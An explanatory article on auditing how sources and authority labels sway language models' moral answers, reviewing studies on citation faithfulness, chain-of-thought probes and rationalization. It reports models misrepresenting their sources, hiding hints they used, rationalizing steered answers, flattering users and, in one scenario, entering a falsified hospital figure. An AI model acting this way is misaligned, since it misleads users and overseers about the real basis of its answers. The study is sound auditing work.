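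The labels' score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential items that the model credits and the share of other items that it correctly leaves out. Guessing scores 0.50. Before any such training, eleven leading models scored 0.50–0.66 when the information was a user's suggested answer. Nine of them credited the suggestion in 1–31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference.

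Training raised four open models' scores to 0.85–0.90 on users' suggestions. On passages that argued for wrong answers to science questions, one model improved from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on the training run. Three trained models reached only 0.75–0.79 on prompts containing two conflicting pieces of information. The lower scores are a concern for moral questions, where a search often returns sources that disagree.

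The training does not automatically carry over to other kinds of information. After one model was trained only on users' suggestions, its score for crediting a search tool's output fell from 0.72 to 0.53. The questions also had short factual answers, so a developer who wants reliable labels on moral advice should train and test on moral sources.

The labels are also limited by the removal test used to assign them. If the AMA's code agrees with a verdict the model would give anyway, the correct label is "none", even if the code supplied every reason and exception. A moral answer would therefore need separate labels for its verdict and its reasons. Zhou and colleagues warn that users may treat "none" as proof that the answer came from the model's own knowledge. For high-stakes uses, they recommend also rerunning the question without each source.

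### Letting a model cite its own view

A model that answers from memory cannot honestly cite a document for every sentence, even if the prompt requires it. Wallat and colleagues suggest that it should either omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source.

*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model reviews the documents, writes down information from memory, and then answers with citations to both. In one example, a document says that negotiators signed the Treaty on European Union in the Netherlands. The model adds from memory that the Dutch capital is Amsterdam, with a stated confidence of 0.8. To produce training examples, the researchers had the model write several passages from memory and used the share containing the right answer as its confidence.

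When a retrieved document contained the answer and Llama-3.1-8B also had the necessary knowledge, the model's references to its own knowledge supported the sentences citing them 86% of the time after training, up from 74% with prompting alone. These figures measure correctness (whether the cited knowledge supports the sentence) but not faithfulness (whether the model used that knowledge to write it).

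The system can also make the opposite error, rewriting a retrieved document and presenting it as the model's own knowledge, which Shen and colleagues call plagiarism. They measured it on questions whose answer was in a document but unknown to the model. Training reduced the rate from 14.3% to 5.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 11.1% to 10.5% in the 70-billion-parameter one. In a moral answer, the model would be presenting a philosopher's argument as its own.

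Moral verdicts also need a different measure of confidence, because there is no agreed fact to check them against. The assistant could write "She should be told. This is my own view, and the AMA's code agrees." The citation would then indicate only agreement. An auditor can check whether the view is the assistant's own by running the question repeatedly without documents. If the verdict appears in 97 of 100 runs, "my own view" is accurate. If it appears in only 40, the retrieved documents probably influenced the verdict, and "my own view" would be misleading.

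## Separating the argument from the name attached to it

An assistant can cite the document that changed its verdict even though the document's reasons had no effect. Suppose an opposing hospital procedure changes the verdict from "she should be told" to "follow the family's request". The procedure's reasons or the hospital's name could have caused that change. The four-arm experiment can't distinguish these causes because both versions of the procedure carry the same name. To distinguish them, the auditor has to vary the text separately from its authority label, meaning the name, title or institution attached to it.

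Experiments often vary an argument and its named source together by accident. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), an evaluation of the model Gemma 4, the authoritative header always came with its own loaded text. The paper acknowledges that separating their effects would require a further condition that pairs the header with neutral text. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gave AI agents the same false claim either as a software tool's output or as prose attributed to a person. At one of four model tiers, the agents deferred to the tool in 7.7% of cases and to the prose in 76.9%. But the named source and the form of delivery changed together, so the difference may have little to do with trust in people.

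### Crossing arguments with labels

The auditor starts with questions on which the model has a settled view and, for each, writes a strong and a weak argument against that view. On the diagnosis question, the strong argument might be that autonomy includes the freedom to leave bad news to relatives, and that a family's request is often good evidence of what the patient would choose. The weak one might be that families have always handled such news. Both support following the family's request, and they should match in length and tone. A few readers who can't see the labels should confirm which is stronger.

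Each argument then appears under a prestigious label, such as a national bioethics council, under an obscure one, such as a local discussion group, and with no label. The AMA's name would be a poor choice, since its real position may be in the model's training data. The model receives each of the six combinations in a separate conversation. The table below gives invented flip rates over 200 questions.

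| | National council | Discussion group | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 50% | 36% | 34% |
| Weak argument | 38% | 12% | 10% |

The auditor can calculate four quantities from it:

- **Effect of the argument** = average of the strong row − average of the weak row = 40 − 20 = 20 points
- **Effect of the prestigious label** = average of the council column − average of the no-label column = 44 − 22 = 22 points
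- **Effect of the obscure label** = 24 − 22 = 2 points
- **Interaction** = the prestigious label's effect on the strong argument − its effect on the weak one = (50 − 34) − (38 − 10) = −12 points

On average, the council's name affects the flip rate about as much as the quality of the argument does, and it helps weak arguments more than strong ones. Without a label, the better argument raises the flip rate by 24 points, but under the council's name it raises it by only 12. A weak argument with the council's name even has a slightly higher flip rate than a strong anonymous one (38% against 34%). The discussion group's name adds almost nothing, so the effect seems to come from prestige rather than from attribution itself.

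Interactions are hard to measure precisely. If we treat the cells as independent samples, the 95% margin is about 6 points either way for the prestigious label's effect but 12 for the interaction, so the −12 could just about be chance. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions. The auditor should also repeat the calculation with odds, because a label can't add much to a flip rate that is already near 100%. In this table, the council's name multiplies the odds of a flip by about 5.5 for weak arguments and 1.9 for strong ones, so its effect is larger for weak arguments on either scale.

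The irrelevant-text arm is still necessary. Suppose irrelevant text flips 8% of verdicts. The weak argument then has an attributable rate of 30% under the council's name but only 2% without a label, so the name accounts for 28 of the 30 points. An auditor who tested only the labelled version would correctly report that the source changed the verdict on 30% of the questions, but would not see how little the argument contributed.

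### What changes moral judgments

The highest figure on moral questions comes from a study without these controls. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had two open models judge moral scenarios, then told them that a consensus of ethicists supported another view. The models changed their judgments in 97.5% of cases, compared with 77.5% after an emotional appeal and 60.0% after an argument about consequences.

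The 97.5% is 39 cases out of 40. A case counted as a flip if the model reported changing its judgment, even if it only modified it. A model that moved from "she should be told" to "she should be told, with her family present" could count. Huang and colleagues therefore call the figure an upper bound on outright reversals. The protocol also describes no control run in which the models reconsidered without a new message, and asking for an updated judgment may itself produce some changes.

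The message invoked authorities and also recommended a position, so the two varied together. The three kinds of message also recommended different positions, so it is risky to attribute the gap between 97.5% and 60.0% to the ethicists' standing. The study is good evidence that these two models readily report a change of mind under this kind of pressure, but it doesn't show how often an ethicist's name reverses a moral verdict.

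In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) kept the content fixed and changed only who was said to hold the view. They asked eight models to place themselves on a seven-point scale between two options in 78 moral dilemmas. They then showed each model a position it had not favoured and attributed it to the model's own previous answer, the user or another AI. They counted a switch when the model then gave this position a higher probability than its original choice.

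GPT-4o switched in 91% of cases when the position was supposedly its own, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. Attribution mattered less in the five newer models, where the switch rates for the model's own supposed answer and another AI's differed by 5 to 27 percentage points. None of these labels named an expert, so the experiment doesn't measure deference to authority. It does show that attribution without an argument can change a moral judgment.

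Wang and Koch also tested every combination of two parts of the wording, the instruction "Note that" and the word "your". On a smaller set of 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o switched in 80.6% of cases with both, 24.2% with only "your", 13.3% with only "Note that" and 10.8% with neither. "Note that" therefore added 56.4 points when "your" was present and 2.5 when it wasn't, an interaction of 53.9 points. Testing "Note that" in only one of these settings would have been badly misleading. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini responded about equally to all four versions.

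### Endorsements that come without an argument

Research on questions with known answers can isolate the label's effect by leaving out the argument. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, saying that someone of a given rank thought a particular answer was right. They tested 11 models with four ranks in each field.

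DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly when no one endorsed an answer. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did. The model also became more confident when the physician endorsed the wrong answer.

Comparing endorsers of different ranks is more reliable than comparing an endorsement with none. On the mathematics questions, Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy rose by 18.5 points when a high-school student endorsed a wrong answer and by 11.4 when a professor did. The wrong answers can hardly have helped, so the extra line probably had an effect of its own. Accuracy was still 7.1 points lower with the professor than with the student. An auditor of moral answers can make the same comparison by adding a row to the crossed table for a verdict with no argument.

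A model can also treat sources and users differently. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, told eight models that a verified source gave a wrong answer to a trivia question. Seven of the models then changed 45–88% of their correct answers to wrong ones. Stronger wording had more effect, and hedged suggestions changed the fewest answers in the five open models. The same wrong answer had less effect on most models when it came from a user claiming expertise, although OLMo-2 responded similarly to the source and the user, and Gemini 3.1 Pro yielded to neither.

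In three open models, Kumar and Chopra identified and removed the internal activity associated with endorsement by a source and by a user. Removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 64–78 points, while removing the user pattern cut it by at most 11. The two patterns are not fully separate, since removing the source pattern in OLMo-3.1 also cut agreement with users by 37 points. Still, a developer who has trained a model not to flatter users can't assume that it will resist a mistaken ethics committee. The tests used trivia questions that the models could already answer, so the percentages don't carry over to moral verdicts.

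### When sources disagree

When a search returns conflicting sources, the labels may decide which one the model follows. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about a fictional person or thing, such as two dates of birth. They made up the sources as well, so the models had no memory of either. To measure the effect of a label, they first recorded the model's preference without any sources:

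**Source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without them**

If a model gives A a probability of 0.50 without sources, and 0.70 when a government registry supports A and a social media user supports B, its source preference is 0.20. Schuster and colleagues ran every pair in both orders.

Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Every model preferred a fact with a source to one marked as having none. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. This is worrying for moral advice, because many websites may copy the same sentence about "what families want" while an ethics code appears once in the search results.

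Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models stated a significant preference for one source but showed a significant preference for the other in their behaviour. Asking an assistant whether it trusts ethics committees more than blogs is therefore no substitute for testing how it uses each source.

A source's label can include its format as well as its name. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave misleading material to six combinations of research software and language model. On average, they adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of cases when the material came from a high-authority source and in 46.2% when it came from a low-authority one. Presentation made a larger difference, with adoption rates of 61.0% for material that looked like a research paper and 37.5% for social media posts. An auditor who changes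 the institution but keeps the abstract, headings and reference list therefore leaves part of the label in place.

### Experiments that varied both

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested whether a note favouring a wrong answer would make a model abandon correct ones. Signing the note as an authority rather than as another participant raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points when the note gave no reason and about 25 when it gave a false one. The interaction is therefore about +15 points, whereas the invented table's is negative. In this one model, a name and a bad argument reinforced each other. Whether a name replaces an argument or strengthens it probably varies between models and tasks, so an auditor has to measure it.

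A source that is persuasive on one text can also be unpersuasive on another. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a preregistered study that attached pairs of sources to six fixed political arguments and asked models to rate the arguments' strength from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Sol gave these average ratings:

| | CODEPINK, an anti-war group | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 |
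| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The source made a difference of about 0.28 on the first argument and almost none on the second. A general preference for one group would have produced similar gaps on both. Loi suggests the models were responding to how well the argument fitted the group's expected position, though the study did not isolate that explanation. The study also had no unattributed version, so one name may have lowered the national-security argument's score or the other may have raised it. This is a good reason to keep the no-label column. GPT-4o showed only small interactions on the pairs tested.

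In a clearer test, *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) varied outlet names and article content independently, using pictures of news articles. The articles carried the names of four reputable and four less reputable outlets, and either cited named people and public records or relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. Both versions had the same facts and were nearly the same length. For each picture, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked whether it showed a credible, trustworthy news source. In the table, a positive score means the model leaned towards "yes".

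| | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable outlet | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Less reputable outlet | −1.00 | −4.21 |

When the outlet's name and the content conflicted, the name decided the answer. Better sourcing raised the score by 3.29 for reputable outlets and 3.21 for the others, so there was almost no interaction between sourcing and reputation. The name prevailed because its effect was 1.79 times as large as that of sourcing, a ratio that ranged from 0.44 to 3.44 across seven models. A named author or an authority quoted in the text had much less influence than the outlet.

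Liao and Cao describe this as deference to the outlet over the evidence. But their question was about the news *source*, and an outlet's record is relevant to that. When they asked instead whether the article cited specific sources, records or figures, the content had a large effect and the outlet had almost none. The model may therefore have been answering each question sensibly. An auditor has to ask about the argument itself to find out whether a name distorts the model's assessment of it.

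### When a name should count

How much influence a label ought to have depends on whether the model can check the claim for itself. Loi distinguishes claims that anyone can inspect, such as the steps of a proof, from testimony, where the speaker's knowledge and motives are part of the evidence. Applied to the doctor's questions, the distinction gives these answers:

| Question | Proper effect of the text | Proper effect of the name |
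|---|---|---|
| What does the AMA's code require? | Decisive | Decisive |
| How did patients fare when families kept a diagnosis from them? | Large | Some, because the model can't inspect the data behind the report |
| Does this argument for following the family succeed? | Decisive | None, except through factual premises that rest on someone's word |

Whether she should be told involves all of these, so showing that the source changed the answer is not enough to show grounding. The verdict can properly change with the association's name if the doctor is asking what the code requires. But if the doctor is asking whether an argument is sound and the verdict still changes with the name, the citation is lending prestige to the answer. Even someone who accepts moral deference would not want a bad inference to be judged sound because a bioethicist's name is attached to it.

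The attribution itself may also be open to reasonable doubt. In an exploratory audit that Loi ran with Claude Sonnet 4, an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public borrowing scored 0.65 without a source and 0.60 when attributed to a leader of the Social Democrats. The model's stated reason was that the position seemed inconsistent with the party's usual stance. That might be a good reason to check the quotation, but it doesn't weaken the argument. In another conversation, an argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when attributed to a politician known for fiscal restraint. The model treated the apparent change of position as a sign that the economic need was severe. An unexpected position can be evidence if the politician really took it and suffered politically for doing so, but here the attribution was part of the experiment.

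Loi therefore recommends that a model separately assess the quality of the argument, the credibility of the source and the plausibility of the attribution. An auditor can ask for each assessment in a separate conversation and check that swapping the name doesn't change the assessment of the argument's quality.

Even when a source's name deserves some weight, a model may give weight to the wrong thing, because models don't always weigh credentials consistently. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compared models' preferences with sensible rankings of sources' credentials. A publication's H5-index, which measures how often others cite its recent articles, was a fairly stable signal, but models treated follower counts and a source's age inconsistently.

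### Hiding names and instructing the model to weigh content

The most direct fix is to hide each document's source until the model has reached a verdict. Software replaces the names of authors, journals and institutions, along with web addresses, with neutral tags such as "Document 1", then restores them in the finished answer so the doctor can check the sources. The software should also put all documents in the same plain format, because a paper-like appearance mattered so much in the research tests.

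*Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) supports this approach. The study had four models make 192,000 assessments of statements on 24 social, political and public-health topics. The University of Zurich's *New Publication* reports that the models generally agreed with one another when they did not know who had written a statement. Loi describes one case from the study in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% without a source to 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The models' agreement without names suggests that the names caused much of the disagreement, but it doesn't show that their judgments were right, since they may share the same mistakes.

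Hiding names doesn't work for questions about rules, because the model can't report what the AMA requires unless the AMA's document is labelled. Factual reports also need the names, at least at a later stage. Even when names are hidden, a model may recognise a well-known text from its wording. Hiding names after the search also doesn't undo the search engine's bias toward famous websites.

A system can deal with some of this by having the model judge the arguments without names first, then giving it the names and asking what they change. If the verdict changes, the answer should explain why, for example because a factual claim came from an unreliable source. The second step is safer in a new conversation that doesn't present the first verdict as the model's own. Otherwise the model may stick to the verdict because it was presented that way, as the models in Wang and Koch's experiment tended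 to do.

An easier fix is to tell the model to judge only the content. Liao and Cao found that one sentence telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect of the outlet's name by 89%. That would shrink the gap between the two kinds of outlet from 5.79 to about 0.6. But Liao and Cao report that *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found, in text-only experiments, that source preferences persisted despite explicit instructions to ignore them. Liao and Cao's instruction may also have worked partly by changing the question from whether the outlet was trustworthy to whether the article was. The instruction is worth trying, but an auditor shouldn't assume an 89% reduction on moral arguments.

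A press release on Germani and Spitale's study, distributed by the German science news service idw, suggests asking the model to score evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments separately and briefly explain each score. It also recommends running the same question with and without the source. That comparison detects a label effect but does not remove it, and it does not detect a model that gives equal weight to every name, however obscure.

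Developers with access to a model's internals can also try removing the internal pattern associated with authority. When Kumar and Chopra did this, agreement with wrong sources on trivia fell from 42.7% to 5.2% in Qwen3.5, but only from 59.9% to 44.0% in GPT-OSS and hardly at all in Gemma 4. They did not test whether the altered models could still benefit from correct sources.

Any repair could remove the label effect by making the model ignore its documents altogether, so the auditor should run the crossed design again afterwards. In the invented table, a successful repair would bring the council's column close to the no-label column, which has 34% for strong arguments and 10% for weak ones. If both rows fell to the 8% that irrelevant text produces, the repair would have removed the influence of the arguments as well as the names.

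## Judging the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some assistants show it to the user. An auditor may read that the assistant weighed the AMA's code against the family's fears, and conclude that the code influenced the verdict. Psychologists have long doubted this kind of inference about people, because people can give sincere and fluent reasons for moral verdicts that those reasons did not produce.

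### Reasons that follow the verdict

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Jonathan Haidt (2001) argued that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions. A person feels that an act is wrong and then looks for reasons, like a lawyer building a case for a client. Haidt thought these reasons could still change other people's intuitions, and that people could sometimes reason their way out of a first reaction, though only rarely.

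Haidt's best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding. He and his colleagues told students about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned dangers such as birth defects, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many kept their verdict but admitted they couldn't explain it.

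Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had people rate their agreement with moral statements on a form that then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just marked. Those arguments can't have produced the original ratings. The experiment shows that a convincing explanation is weak evidence of how someone reached a view, though it doesn't show that the original ratings had no reasons behind them.

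Haidt's critics question how much moral reasoning is justification after the fact. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many people didn't believe the siblings would escape harm, so harm could have been their actual reason for objecting. After excluding these people and those who thought incest wrong in itself, they found almost nobody dumbfounded. Pizarro and Bloom (2003) had earlier replied to Haidt that prior reasoning can shape a quick intuition. For example, someone who became vegetarian because of an argument may later feel immediate disgust at meat.

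Reasons can also change a verdict on the spot. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, gave people a strong or a weak argument in defence of Julie and Mark. The strong argument was more persuasive only when people had extra time to think. Haidt was probably right that people often find their reasons after reaching a verdict, but the evidence doesn't show that they nearly always do.

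### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

With a model, researchers can look for the answer before it has written any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded each model's internal activations at the last point before its reasoning began, sorted 500 examples by the answer the model eventually gave, and computed a direction:

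**Answer direction = average activations before "yes" − average activations before "no"**

They then measured how closely the activations for 500 new questions pointed in this direction, a method called a probe. The probe's score below is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The last two columns show how often the answer changed when the researchers replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, or with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer.

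| Task | Probe score | Changed after removal | Changed after contrary reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is this sports statement plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

To test whether the direction affects the answer as well as predicting it, Cox and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of the direction to their activations as they wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Some steered models invented support for the new answer. One wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and another defended "telling on people" by equating it with whistleblowing. Others stated correct premises and drew a conclusion that didn't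 follow. In a sample of 200 flipped answers, 108 contained both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, so most did not rationalize the new answer neatly.

The first task is the closest to a moral one, and its results seem to count against written reasoning, but its questions were about short actions such as "keeping things clean", and reasoning barely changed the models' accuracy. The answer to a contested case like the diagnosis question may depend more on the reasoning, as it did in the logic puzzles. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly. In a test of GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length, the probe was much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had hardly more effect than steering in a random direction.

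It is also unclear what a moral probe detects. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined 14 models and found that the components involved in moral verdicts were mostly used for good-or-bad judgments of any kind, while many apparent moral features responded to a moral word at the end of the prompt. A probe that predicts "she should be told" might be detecting the model's positive judgment of honesty, before the model has weighed honesty against anything else.

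Studies of reasoning models disagree about when an answer becomes fixed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and later steps leave its probability unchanged. If an assistant first discusses the code after that step, the discussion can't have influenced the verdict. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model wrote any reasoning, whether it would call an outside tool. Steering reversed 7–79% of decisions, depending on the model and test, and the model often justified the reversal in its reasoning. A web search is a tool call, so a model may also decide whether to search before it discusses the need.

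*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the answer a model favoured kept changing during step-by-step calculations and usually became stable only near the end. An answer read partway through may therefore not be final, so an auditor with access to the model should interrupt the reasoning at several points and ask for the verdict each time to find out when it stops changing.

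### What the text itself can reveal

Auditors without that access can look for an early verdict in the text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rule skips the opening summary of the case, divides the remaining analysis into thirds, and checks whether a verdict appears in the first third before the model has considered the other side. Loaded words about one party and rhetorical questions also count as signs of an early verdict.

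Stating a verdict only at the end of the reasoning is weak evidence that the model hadn't already settled on it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model both a question and its answer and had it write reasoning that connected them. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of words the reasoning shared with the answer. But it increased a measure of how much knowing the answer helped the model predict each next word, which suggests that the reasoning depended more on the answer even though it looked more independent. An instruction to "consider both sides before deciding" could have a similar effect on moral reasoning.

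A model's failure to mention a source is also only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models that had demonstrably used a hint mentioned it only 25–39% of the time.

### Principled language

Models also tend to discuss any moral question in the language of rights and principles. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas, including one about a doctor telling the truth. Another model sorted the responses into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying abstract principles. It placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% in the human comparison figures. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as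 a moral philosopher, made no significant difference.

Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of lower stages. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Across all the models, though, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism", by which they mean the models learned in training how mature moral reasoning sounds without going through the development that normally produces it.

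Kohlberg's stages are a doubtful basis for that conclusion. Carol Gilligan objected that they undervalue care for particular people, and later reviews found the highest stages rare or absent in many societies outside the urban West. Kohlberg dropped the sixth stage from his scoring manual because so few people reached it. A more specific problem with the mismatch finding is that it assigns stages to choices. Kohlberg scored the structure of a person's reasons, and people at the same stage could defend opposite choices.

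Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that developers may train models to use the kind of language that scores at Kohlberg's highest stages, and that the AI judges may also prefer this language. Part of their human baseline comes from the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars that did not measure Kohlberg's stages. The study is therefore better evidence about how models write than about whether they reason.

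If models discuss dignity and autonomy in almost any dilemma, a paragraph about autonomy doesn't show an auditor that a retrieved article supplied the idea.

### When deliberation changes what a model does

A model's written reasoning sometimes shapes its choice rather than justifying it afterward. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked open models which action was right in a situation, then put them in that situation and asked them to choose. In one scenario, a hospital administrator named Dana can save three jobs, including her own, by recording the average emergency-room wait as 29 minutes instead of 38. OLMo-3-7B consistently judged the honest entry right, but entered the false figure in 20 of 32 runs.

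Reblitz-Richardson then had two models reason about what was at stake before they acted. In a control run, the models restated the situation at similar length without evaluating it. Compared with the control, this reasoning lowered the probability of the wrongful action by 7.7 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 35.0 in Llama-3.1-8B, so extra text alone probably didn't cause the drop. The two effects aren't comparable, because OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the limit in only 8% of runs, compared with 90% for Llama.

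For OLMo-3, the experiment also tested a restatement that began with one sentence naming the relevant norm and contained no other moral reasoning. This produced about a third of the full effect (uncertainty range 18–64%). A retrieved code also names a norm, so it might influence an action similarly, even if the model never discusses the code's arguments.

Deliberation doesn't necessarily lead to the kinder action. In a further 264 scenarios, following a written approval rule would harm an absent third party, and openly breaking it would prevent the harm. Deliberation made both models less likely to break the rule, although Llama mostly switched to contacting the person who could approve an exception. After reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B switched directly between following and breaking the rule in 44 scenarios, and in 42 of them it switched to following it. An assistant that reasons carefully about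 a hospital procedure may therefore be more likely to follow it, even when doing so harms the patient.

These results agree with those of Cox and colleagues. Removing the reasoning rarely changed an easy answer, but contrary reasoning often did, so the reasoning can influence a verdict even when the model would have reached the same one without it. An auditor who can edit the reasoning should try both changes on the questions they are auditing.

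### Asking the model what it relied on

Another approach is to ask the model whether the source mattered, then remove the source to test its reply. Zhou and colleagues found that the reply can depend on whether the model gives it in its reasoning or in its final answer. A model trained to acknowledge a user's influence in its reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.74 there, but did no better than guessing in its final answer. When a model trained to report influence in its final answer failed to do so, it presented the influenced answer as its own knowledge in 32 of 50 cases.

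The form of the question matters too. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had Claude build a collection of facts and short summaries from 300 cancer-research abstracts, 61 of them retracted. For each item, Claude listed sets of evidence and claimed that each set alone was enough to support it. Choudhary deleted some of the evidence and asked Claude five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion from the rest.

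When Claude gave one list for a whole summary, its claims were wrong about two-thirds of the time in both main tests, always because the summary no longer held up. When it gave a separate list for each sentence, its claims were right 100% and 88% of the time. The first tests covered only 28 summaries with a clear result, and ten further random deletions gave a lower error rate of 41%. Claude also wrote much shorter sentences when each needed its own list, which probably made the task easier. An auditor should still ask separately about the verdict, each reason and each exception.

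Asking a model to imagine not having a piece of information can make its answer worse. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 520 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without details of a person's race and gender. On average, including the details shifted the odds of "yes" by a factor of about 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and 47 in GPT-4.1. When the researchers included the details but asked the models to answer as if they didn't know them, these factors grew to about 235 and 10,000. Even shifts this large may not change an answer that is already nearly certain, but they show that the models were poor at simulating their own ignorance, a difficulty people also have, known as hindsight bias.

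Christian and Mazor also wrote 60 disputes between two people and varied which person was the user. Both models still favoured the user's side when told to answer as if they didn't know which side was the user's. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at predicting how they would answer without that information. But an auditor never has to rely on the prediction, because they can remove the information and ask the model.

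### Scoring the prediction

The auditor can turn this into a test of whether the model knows when a source changed its verdict:

1. **Get the answer and the prediction.** The auditor asks the question with the source in view. After the answer, they ask what the verdict would have been without that source: "tell", "withhold" or "it depends". They save the prediction before running anything else.
2. **Run the condition.** In five new conversations, the auditor asks the same question without the source and leaves any other documents unchanged. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) also recommends new conversations for tests of this kind.
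3. **Classify the result.** Using Choudhary's thresholds, the verdict survives if at least four of the five runs repeat it, and changes if at most one does. The auditor reports the remaining cases as undecided.
4. **Score the predictions.** The auditor counts how often the model correctly predicted a change and how often it correctly predicted no change.

Suppose 200 questions give clear results:

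| | Verdict changes without the source | Verdict survives |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a change | 14 | 16 |
| Model predicted no change | 26 | 144 |

The model was right on 158 questions, or 79%, slightly below the 80% it would have scored by always predicting "no change". Balanced accuracy is more informative. The model correctly predicted 14 of the 40 changes (35%) and 144 of the 160 cases where the verdict stayed the same (90%). These average 62.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on this model's claim that it would have reached the same verdict anyway.

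The same questions can show whether reading the reasoning helps. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence that models' explanations do help others predict their behaviour, and measures the benefit as:

**Gain = accuracy of predictions made with the explanation − accuracy without it**

To adapt this, the auditor gives a second model the question, the source and the verdict, and asks whether the verdict would be the same without the source. The auditor then repeats the test with the written reasoning included. If balanced accuracy rises, say from 60% to 75%, the reasoning contains useful information about the source's influence. If it doesn't rise, the reasoning hasn't helped the second model judge that influence.

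Removing a source is also a limited test. Abbas and colleagues found that the drop in an answer's probability after a passage was removed was only slightly better than chance at identifying whether a claim came from the passages or from memory. They suggest that removal weakens support for every possible answer at once, without forcing the model to choose between them. The auditor should therefore also ask the model to predict what it would conclude if the source recommended the opposite, and then run that condition. In the diagnosis case, a model might correctly predict that it would still answer "she should be told" without the hospital procedure, but fail to predict that a reversed procedure would change its verdict to "withhold".

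## Measuring what citations do to readers

Tests on a model can help show that an answer doesn't rest on its source, but only experiments on readers can show whether the citation still makes it more credible. Researchers have run such experiments on factual questions and public issues. Experiments on moral advice have varied the arguments and the adviser, but apparently not the citations.

### Relevant, random and missing citations

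In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each group's answers had zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links that belonged to other people's questions.

The software found even the relevant links by running a web search on the finished answer, so every citation in the trial was unfaithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition. Participants still trusted answers with citations more than answers without them.

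| Citations | Mean trust | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
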